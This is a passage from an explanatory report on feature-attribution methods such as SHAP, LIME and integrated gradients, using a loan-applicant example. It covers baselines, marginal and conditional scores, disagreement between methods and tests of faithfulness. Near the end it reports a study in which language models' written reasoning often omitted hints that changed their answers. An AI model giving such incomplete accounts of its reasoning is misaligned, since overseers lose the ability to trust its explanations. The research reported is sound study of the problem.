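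The third row compares the applicant with a neighbour who has equally high debt and no other problem. The lender gave him a score of 30 and a loan, and she wants to know why it treated her differently. Debt cannot explain the difference because they both have it, so it drops from first place to last. Income gets 40 points, its own 10 plus all 30 for the combination. Every row is correct, but a reader who saw only the third could easily conclude that debt played no part in the refusal, although the applicant would have got the loan without the high debt.

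### Choosing the baseline

Whoever runs the method chooses the baseline, sometimes by keeping the software's default. A common choice is an input of all zeros, but the meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simple model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model's prediction for him is the same.

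The lender could run into this by accident. If its database had a column for "adequate income" instead of "low income", an all-zeros baseline would describe someone with low income and no other problem. The starting value would be 20, debt would get 50, the late payment 5 and income 0.

Using the average of each feature avoids the coding problem, but the average of a yes-or-no feature doesn't describe a real person. Chen and colleagues note that the average gender in a dataset may be half male and half female. A single reference also gives no credit to a feature that matches it, such as an image pixel of the same colour, even if the model relies on that feature.

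A lender sometimes has a good reason to choose a baseline that gives a feature no points. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that a declined applicant would learn more from a baseline that shares the features she cannot change, such as her age, so that only features she can change receive points. If our applicant cannot remove the late payment from her record, the lender could compare her with someone who also has one. The starting value would then be 15, and the scores 25, 35 and 0. They acknowledge that people would have to do more work to select a baseline and understand how the scores depend on it. Choosing the baseline also gives the lender a good deal of discretion. A lender that preferred not to discuss income could choose a reference applicant with low income and send an accurate list that omitted income.

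With a population baseline, the choice of population matters in the same way. Chen and colleagues use the example of an older man's predicted risk of death. If the baseline is people of all ages, his age would probably account for much of his predicted risk, but if it is other older men, the scores would show what sets him apart from them.

### Ways to represent an absent feature

Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output when some features are absent. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the software has to substitute values for the missing features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants of the Shapley value that differ only in how they do this, and found "little consensus" on which to use in practice. Most variants belong to one of four types.

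| Approach | What replaces the absent feature | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Its value in one chosen case | The scores depend heavily on that case |
| Marginal | Its values in cases drawn from the whole population | The resulting combinations may be unrealistic |
| Conditional | Its values in cases that match the person on the features already present | Few cases may match |
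| Counterfactual | Its values in cases with a different outcome | Different outcomes can be reached in several ways |

The marginal approach amounts to calculating scores against many fixed references and averaging them, as in the second row of the loan table. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), fixed references and marginal averages have been the easiest approaches to use because they work directly on the existing model.

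Conditional averages are much harder to calculate. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in a dataset will have exactly that height, so the average may come from one or two people. An analyst can accept anyone within 0.025 feet, but then has to decide what counts as similar for every feature, and still finds fewer matches as the number of features grows. The alternative is to train another model to estimate the averages. Its errors then carry into the explanation, and they are difficult to measure because nobody knows the true averages.

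Counterfactual baselines suit an applicant who wants to know how she differs from people who got a loan. In the population where half the applicants have each problem, the lender approves everyone except those with both low income and high debt. Measured against the approved applicants, the starting value is 22.5 and the scores are 21.7 for income, 28.3 for debt and 2.5 for the late payment.

Another version searches for a change to her own application that would have reversed the decision. Removing the high debt would have reversed it, and when her application is compared with that changed one, debt gets 50 points and everything else gets 0. Removing the low income would also have reversed it, and in that comparison income gets 40 points and everything else gets 0. A lender that reported only one of these comparisons would give her one clear reason and hide the other.

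### True to the model or true to the data

When features are independent of one another, as in the population above, marginal and conditional scores are the same. In real data they usually differ, because people with low incomes may also have more debt, for example. A second, simpler loan model shows what happens. It ignores income and uses only debt:

risk score = 20 + 40D

Half of the population has both high debt and low income, and the other half has neither. The average score is therefore 40, and an applicant with both scores 60. The 20-point difference has to be attributed to income, debt or both.

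| Features present | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Low income | 40 | 60 |
| High debt | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| **Score for income** | **0** | **10** |
| **Score for debt** | **20** | **10** |

The two columns differ only in the second row. With income present and debt absent, the marginal method draws debt values from the whole population, so the average stays at 40. The conditional method draws them only from people with low incomes, who all have high debt, so the average rises to 60. The Shapley rule then gives income 20 points when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 10.

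Researchers disagree about which pair of scores is right, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. The debate is harder to follow because papers use different terms. Many call marginal scores "interventional" and conditional scores "observational".

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal scores with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the computer. Low income and high debt may be linked in the world, but the model's output depends only on the entered values. If a clerk changed the income field and left the debt field alone, the second loan model would return the same score, so income should get 0. The conditional method gives it 10 because a person's low income is evidence about her debt, even though the model doesn't use that link between income and debt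 in the population.

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and his co-authors argued that the approximation was the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse. In their experiments on linear models, which are weighted sums of features, marginal scores came closer to the correct attributions. This is weaker support than it seems, because they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is the marginal score for a linear model.

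Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional scores on practical grounds. They trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, but it used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional scores also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model ignored a particular feature could therefore wrongly conclude that the model used it.

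They also found that conditional scores can be unstable. If every value in a person's record is unique in the data, the first feature included narrows the population to that one person and gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give sex and body mass index identical scores. Loosening the definition of a match reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how loose it is.

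Their broader objection is to the claim that Shapley values are the only fair way to divide credit. The axioms allow only one division once the averages are fixed, but marginal and conditional averages each produce their own set of Shapley values. In the conditional column above, income changes the average, so giving it 10 points breaks no Shapley axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. Crediting features in one fixed order also meets the proof's three conditions, so the proof has to assume symmetry separately.

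#### The case for conditional scores

A marginal score of 0 can mislead anyone who wants to learn which circumstances go with a high risk, because it may only mean that the model used a related feature instead. Suppose a rival lender uses 20 + 40I, which counts income and ignores debt. Since the two problems always occur together, both lenders give every real applicant the same risk score. Yet the rival's marginal scores are 20 for income and 0 for debt, the reverse of the first lender's. The conditional scores are 10 each at both lenders.

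Something similar may occur in medical data. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten features from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models were about equally accurate, and SHAP ranked the same three features highly in most of them, but body mass index came third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. Many of the features were correlated, and the researchers warn that a feature closely associated with the disease can get a low score because another feature has already given the model the same information. Some of the variation could also be chance, since the test set had only 300 people.

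The marginal method also runs the model on combinations of inputs that nobody in the population has. To calculate its second row in the table, it has to combine a low income with low debt. The simple formula still works for this combination, but a complex model has no data from which to learn a sensible output, and the scores depend on whatever it returns.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that both approaches are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested each on a task they thought suited it. The first test used a model of loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, set the top ones to their average values one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. For some applicants, the conditional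 ranking had placed features that the model barely used near the top. But the test favoured marginal scores from the start, because for this type of model they measure how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average.

The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to genes the model had dropped. But marginal scores did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Switching models took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific work, then,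 it may be easier to handle correlation when building the model.

A third use is detecting hidden discrimination. The same researchers used a model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. Body mass index had a marginal score of 0 but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with waist size and other features the model did use. If the omitted feature had been ethnicity, a nonzero conditional score could have alerted an auditor that other features were acting as a substitute for it. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it an error to give a nonzero score to a feature the model does not use. An auditor cannot tell from a conditional score whether a model uses a sensitive feature directly or through a related one, so the score works best as a prompt for further checks.

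Marginal scores seem the better choice for our applicant. She wants to know what the lender's model did with her application, and a higher income with the same debt would not have helped her under the second formula. In real life, though, a higher income might let her pay off the debt. *Causal Shapley Values* accounts for such effects using a map of which features influence which.

This 2020 paper shows that the results match marginal scores when two features are related only through a common cause. In the second loan model, income would get a score of 0 if job losses separately caused low income and high debt, and 10 if low income itself caused high debt. But hardly anyone has a reliable map of these causal links, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey.

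In practice, the choice of software often determines whether a score is marginal or conditional. The 2022 survey classes KernelSHAP as marginal, but it classes the version of TreeSHAP that follows both branches of a tree as roughly conditional. Two SHAP tools can therefore give the same applicant different scores even when both work correctly.

### Points, log-odds and probabilities

Scores also depend on the unit of the model's output. The loan model uses points, but many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome work in log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

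log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. Models use this scale because they can add up contributions on it without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. The scale makes scores harder for readers to interpret, because the same score can represent very different changes in probability.

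| Starting probability | Probability after adding 1 in log-odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

The final prediction is easy to convert to a percentage, but the individual scores have no fixed conversion rate. Suppose two features each add 1 in log-odds to a starting probability of 50%. Whichever is added first raises the probability to 73%, and the other then raises it to 88%. The Shapley rule gives each feature 19 percentage points, but that figure would change if the other feature had a different value.

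Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, calculated the scores for a model with two unrelated features in three units: log-odds, probability and the final yes-or-no decision. The starting value, the most important feature and even the sign of a score could differ depending on the unit. They did not establish how common these disagreements are in real systems.

The starting values differ because averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging log-odds and then converting the average to a probability. If half of a population has a 50% risk and the other half a 95% risk, the average probability is 72.5%, but the average log-odds convert to a probability of 81%.

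A feature can score zero when the model's output is measured in log-odds and above zero when it is measured as a probability. Suppose a model's log-odds are 1 + x, and x is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. Someone with x = 0 has average log-odds, so x gets a score of 0. Her probability is 73%, while the average of the three possible probabilities is 65%, so x gets a score of +8 percentage points on the probability scale. The average is lower because the probability can fall much further from 73% than it can rise.

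Scores can change again when they explain the decision itself. If the lender codes a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compares the original applicant with someone who has no problems, income and debt get 0.5 each and the late payment gets 0. Debt no longer ranks above income. Kumar and Chandran add that decision scores jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

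### What to print beside a score

"High debt: +35" would be much easier to interpret with a note beneath it: "Points on our risk score, compared with an applicant who has none of these problems and scores 10. We decline applications that score above 40." The unit keeps the applicant from reading 35 as a percentage. From the baseline, she can see whose application the lender compared with hers, and so which problems the list might leave out because both applicants have them.

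The starting value lets her check the sum and shows how close the comparison case was to refusal. An applicant who starts from 10 can gain 30 points and still get the loan, but one who starts from the population average of 35 can gain only 5. A score of 16.25 measured from 35 therefore crosses the limit, while a score of 25 measured from 10 does not. Where features are correlated, the note should also state whether the lender filled in absent values from all applicants or only from similar ones, because in the debt-only model that choice alone changes income's score from 0 to 10.

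## Why do methods give different scores, and can tests show which is right?

Methods give different scores because they define importance differently, many use random samples, and equally accurate models can rely on different features. Researchers have devised tests to show which scores are faithful, but every test has a weakness, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

### How often methods disagree

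For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the scores were not comparable, because LIME's scores are the coefficients of a fitted sum and SHAP's are shares of a total. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

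The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Two lists of scores from the loan example illustrate them. When the applicant is compared with someone who has no problems, the scores are 35 for debt, 25 for income and 5 for the late payment. When the applicant is compared with the neighbour whose only problem is high debt, they are 40 for income, 5 for the late payment and 0 for debt. The first four measures use only the top features, here the top two.

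| Measure | What it counts | Result for the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.5 |
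| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 1/3 |

None of these six measures uses the size of a score, so the scores from removing one problem at a time (debt 50, income 40, late payment 5) agree perfectly with the Shapley values (35, 25 and 5) on all of them.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and, by their count, eight predictive models. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input. The datasets covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

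For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two rankings for those defendants were closer to reversed than to identical. On news articles, the researchers compared the 11 highest-scoring words, and most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of them in the same position. Results for photographs were mixed. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of an image, they shared 95% of their top features, put 85% in the same position and gave 92% the same sign. But when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, their rank correlation was 0.001, so their rankings were almost unrelated.

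Some of the apparent agreement is due to chance. The defendant records had only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random selections of five features from seven would share 71% of their features on average.

In the last part of the study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP's explanation 67% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. A match with intuition is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

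The paper reports that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to settle disagreements or did not know how to settle them. This was 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two participants suggested measuring fidelity.

More recent work on credit data has found the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. Two random lists of ten from the 17 features would share about six, so an overlap of eight is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German loan applications. The methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length and size and the state of the applicant's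 current account, but they did not always agree on the direction or size of a feature's effect.

### Different definitions

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they treat correlated features and how much of an interaction they credit to each feature. The treatment of correlated features explains why income scored 0 or 10 in the debt-only loan model, depending on how the software filled in absent values. The treatment of interactions affects the loan applicant's 30 joint points from income and debt. Adding each problem alone to a clean application credits neither feature with those points, the Shapley rule credits each with half, and removing one problem at a time credits each with all 30.

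These results differ because they measure different things about the same formula, not because any of them is an error. Running the software for longer would not bring them closer together.

The gap can be much larger when an interaction reverses a feature's effect. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, a model includes the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Raising X₁ therefore raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half. A method that measures X₁ alone averages these two effects and gives it a score of zero, while one that includes the whole interaction in the score gives it a large one.

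They propose dividing the cases into groups within which the interaction disappears. The lender could explain applicants with high debt separately from everyone else. In that group, low income always adds 40 points, so all three methods would give it 40. The drawback is that high debt would get no points, as in the earlier comparison with the indebted neighbour.

Definitions also explain a pattern in the study by Krishna and colleagues. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs did not agree with each other. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while multiplying it by the input estimates how much the feature contributed to the output. For example, if a model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of debt and 1 point for every late payment,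 an applicant with £500 of debt and ten late payments would have debt ranked first by gradient (2 against 1) but late payments ranked first by contribution (10 against 1).

When two methods disagree in this way, the question of which is correct usually has no answer. Sarpong and Commey argue that it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. A lender can still choose badly, for instance by giving sensitivity scores to an applicant who asked what had counted against her.

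### Random samples

The same method can also give different scores each time it is run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case the same and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 people to supply values for absent features. With one type of neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. With the same type of network and two much smaller datasets, one on loans and one on diabetes, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

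Hwang and colleagues found that explanations looked stable between runs when measured by numerical distance, but the list of top three features often changed. The difference between these results probably depends on how close the top scores are. An applicant who receives reasons in order would notice changes that a developer monitoring only the numerical distance would miss.

Explanations were generally steadier for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but the reverse was true for several models of the borrowers' data.

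The researchers also tried replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the population, made by grouping similar people. This greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, on the borrowers' data, 78% to 90% of the lists of top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full dataset. The summary had changed the baseline, so the software was consistently calculating something slightly different.

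Hwang and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the results vary. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a specialised processor, which makes repetition slow for a whole portfolio. But each borrower took only about ten seconds, so a lender could repeat the calculation to check the reasons in a single refusal letter. For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids this variation because it calculates its result exactly.

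The variation between repeated runs also gives a baseline for judging other changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numerical features, such as income, into bands. The top of the ranking never changed, but with three bands of equal width, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list. With five or more bands, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two ordinary runs, so a user who compared single runs could not have detected any effect.

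### Equally accurate models

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The two lenders described earlier, one counting only debt and the other only income, gave every real applicant the same risk score because debt problems and income problems always occurred together. A faithful method should explain the two lenders' scores differently.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) looked for this effect by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) on 24 datasets. The analysis included only cases in which all five models made the same prediction. Across 93,510 comparisons of SHAP scores, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the top three features. For example, one tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated some defendants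 as high risk, but the tree-based model gave most weight to previous convictions and the logistic regression gave most weight to age.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The models gave the same yes-or-no answer, but one could have given it a probability of 51% and another 99%. The logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79%, compared with about 82% for the others. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the difference may come from the explanation software. Even so, the average rank correlation between pairs of tree-based models, all explained with TreeSHAP, was only 0.68.

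The direction of a feature's effect can also change between models. In their heart-attack study, Salih and colleagues used LIME to explain four models' predictions for the same person. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart-attack prediction in two models and against it in the other two. Body mass index counted towards it in one model and against it in three.

Thackshanaramana suggests measuring how much several models agree about a case and flagging explanations where agreement is low. This would help a researcher who wanted to know which features carry information about an outcome. It is less useful to a declined applicant, who needs to know which features led to the rejection in the model that was actually used, even if other models would have relied on different ones.

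### Deletion and insertion tests

Research has shown that a model's owner can manipulate scores, so an auditor has good reason to test them before relying on them. The most common tests involve removing features and observing the model's output.

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each removal. If the most important features are at the top, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference case and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Analysts usually plot the results as a curve and measure the area under it. With three features, a simple average serves the same purpose.

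| Order tested | Risk score after each deletion | Average (lower is better) | Risk score after each insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, late payment | 25, 15, 10 | 16.7 | 30, 70, 75 | 58.3 |
| Income, debt, late payment | 35, 15, 10 | 20.0 | 20, 70, 75 | 55.0 |
| Late payment, debt, income | 70, 20, 10 | 33.3 | 15, 35, 75 | 41.7 |

The first order does best on both tests, and putting the late payment first does much worse. A list that passes therefore has the features with the most effect near the top. But Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and removing one problem at a time all produce the first order here, so they all get the same result, and the tests cannot show whether debt should get 35 points or 50.

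The main objection is that removing features creates inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Every combination in the loan table could describe a real applicant, but this is not true of most data. If an analyst replaces the age of a 45-year-old who has worked for 20 years with a typical value of 25, the new input describes someone who started work at five. Covering part of a photograph with grey squares has a similar effect. The output may change because the model has lost important information or because it responds erratically to unfamiliar inputs, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

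The replacement values affect the test's result, just as the baseline affects the scores. A method that uses the same replacement values as the test has an advantage, which was the weakness of the earlier LendingClub comparison between marginal and conditional scores.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It has four steps:

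1. Calculate the scores for every case in the training and test data.
2. In each case, replace a given share of the highest-scoring features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test cases.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing features at random.

The new model is trained on data with gaps, so the gaps no longer differ from what it learned on. If accuracy falls faster than it does when features are removed at random, the method has found features that carry information about the outcome. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that many popular methods did no better than random, and that the ranking of methods varied between datasets.

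However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that made the decision. For the lender that counts only debt, a faithful explanation assigns all the importance to debt. But if high debt and low income always occur together, a model retrained without debt will learn to use income and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the explanation a poor score, although it described the original model perfectly.

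The pattern of missing values can also reveal the answer. Suppose a method ranks debt first for risky applicants and income first for safe ones. Once each applicant's top-ranked feature is removed, only risky applicants are missing a debt figure. The new model can learn this rule, and its accuracy then stays high even though the method chose the right features.

Retraining can also be impractical because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, people often use these explanations without access to the underlying model. An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the results could not retrain the lender's system.

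### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2018. A neural network's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. The researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the explanations. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so an explanation that reflected its workings should have changed.

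Plain gradients passed this check, but some methods failed it. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of highlighting important pixels, produced nearly the same picture after the researchers had randomised the upper layers of the network. It mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph. Such pictures look convincing because people also recognise objects by their outlines, but an edge detector could have drawn something similar without using the model.

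In the loan example, the equivalent test would replace the 10, 20, 5 and 30 in the formula with random numbers. If a method still ranked debt first every time, its scores would probably reflect a general assumption about lending rather than this lender's formula.

Failing the check is strong evidence against a method, but passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. A program that used the model's weights to generate random scores would pass. The result can also depend on how the analyst compares the two pictures, since an explanation may keep its outline while the signs and sizes of the scores change.

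### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they already know and check whether a method recovers them. They usually write a formula or plant a signal in the data, confirm that the model uses it, run the explanation method, and compare the scores with the truth. Vitale and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they inserted irrelevant passages into prompts, because a passage with no effect should score close to zero.

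A method that passes gets the right answer at least for that model. But real systems are more complex, and Krishna and colleagues note that the true importance of those systems' features is usually unavailable. A method could do well on a ten-line formula and badly on a large neural network.

The loan formula is known, but it does not determine how to divide the 30 joint points between income and debt. A researcher who chose 25 and 35 as their true scores would favour the Shapley rule before the test began. Tests with known answers work best where the definitions of importance agree, such as for features that the model ignores or that affect the output independently of the others.

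*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations without needing a known answer. It checks whether differences between the explanations of similarly accurate models match differences in how those models respond to altered inputs. Neither LIME nor SHAP was entirely correct about the direction of these changes. LIME's rankings varied less between models than SHAP's did on both datasets in the study, which suggests that LIME's simplified sums can hide real differences. On data about wine quality, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models in every test case, though the models may really have relied on the same feature because the dataset was simple.

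Different tests do not reliably rank the same method first either. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found the same problem when comparing tests on tabular data. If a developer reports only one test, the choice of test may have determined which method scored best.

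### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to avoid these problems because they are part of the model. When a language model processes text, the weights determine how much information it takes from each word. They are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made importance scores.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this reading by studying networks that classified texts and answered questions. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If a model gives the same answer whether its attention is on "terrible" or on "the", it is hard to claim that attention to "terrible" explains the answer.

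Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one case at a time without changing the rest of the network. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so the altered weights might not belong to any model that training could produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then gave both sets of weights to a much simpler network that processed each word separately. This network performed better with the original weights, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

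Their results also supported part of the criticism. On some tasks, a network that gave every word equal attention did about as well as the original, so attention could hardly explain the predictions on those tasks.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's second argument is strong if an explanation must be the only account that fits the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not accept that requirement, since several accounts of a decision may be valid. The comparison with gradients is weaker evidence under either definition, because it shows that two methods disagree but not which is wrong. Both papers studied networks that are small by today's standards. Large language models have many layers of attention, and after the first layer each position already contains information from other words, so a high weight on a word may reflect information from elsewhere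 in the text.

### Tests on large language models

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its answer by asking the model which words mattered and then hiding them. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues did this with several openly available models, replacing the words each model listed with a redaction marker and submitting the edited text in a new session. If the listed words were necessary, the model should no longer have been able to reach its original answer. How faithful the explanations were varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, so success in one setting did not reliably predict success in another.

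This is a deletion test, but it partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Redacted documents already exist, and the tester can explain in a language model's instructions that some words have been redacted. An image classifier can't be given similar instructions about a grey square covering part of an image.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a version of the known-answer test. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. A faithful explanation of those answers would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and the test examined written reasoning rather than importance scores. The same design could test scores, since a hint that changed the answer should rank near the top. A method that passed might still miss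 weaker influences that nobody had planted.

### Training models so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to remove disagreement by changing the model. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors. They added a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients:

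total penalty = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

A higher λ gives agreement more weight in training, and at 0 the network trains as usual. The disagreement term combines the correlation between the two sets of scores with the correlation between their rankings.

On a dataset of Californian house prices, with λ set to 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, also rose, from 56% to 79%. The networks became less accurate, by under two percentage points in one example using electricity data, but remained more accurate than a simple linear model on all three of the study's datasets.

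The method probably works by making the network simpler. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient become more alike when the gradient hardly changes between the reference and the case, as in a weighted sum. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected their penalty to push networks toward gradients that change less.

The lender could do something similar by deleting the 30-point rule for combined low income and high debt. Without that interaction, the methods would agree, but the lender would have a different policy. An applicant with low income, high debt and no late payment would score 40 instead of 70, and the lender would approve the loan. The new policy might be better or worse at predicting who repays.

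Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods does not in itself make a model easier to interpret. They see it as a useful check, because the choice of method matters less when several methods give the same answer. *XALIGN* similarly argues that agreement makes a result less likely to come from the quirks of one technique, but does not prove that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal.

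Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. If the database records "adequate income" and the baseline is all zeros, as in the earlier example, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all give the declined applicant's income 0 points. None would show that she would have got the loan with an adequate income.

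## What cannot be concluded from the scores alone?

Even when the scoring method is sound, a loan applicant cannot tell from a feature's score alone how the model's output would change if she changed the feature, whether the decision depended on it, or whether it causes people to fail to repay. Researchers have proved several results about these limits, but each relies on assumptions, and some critics question whether the results matter in practice.

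### Which way the output would move

Suppose a risk model uses one feature, the number of credit cards an applicant has, and the values 0 to 4 are equally common. Two lenders use different versions of the model.

| Number of cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's output | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Second lender's output | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

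A feature's score alone does not show how the output would change if the feature changed. For example, two lenders might use different models whose only input is the number of credit cards an applicant has. If both models have an average output of 20 and give an applicant with two cards an output of 40, her cards get a score of +20 from both. But a third card could raise her output to 50 at the first lender and lower it to 10 at the second. If both lenders decline anyone above 40, she would lose the loan at the first and be well below the cutoff at the second. A longer calculation would not reveal this difference, because with a single feature, any method whose scores add up to the difference from the average must return +20.

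A score of zero does not mean that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. If the first lender's output for four cards were 100 instead of 0, the average would be 40 and the applicant's score would be 0, but a third card would add 10 points. A feature can also have a nonzero score when small changes to it have no effect. If the outputs for zero to four cards were 0, 40, 40, 40 and 0, her score would be +16, but one card more or fewer would not change the output.

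Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the whole difference from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

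The theorem also needs two assumptions about the case and the model:

- The feature can vary over a range around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some cases outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple bent line outside it.

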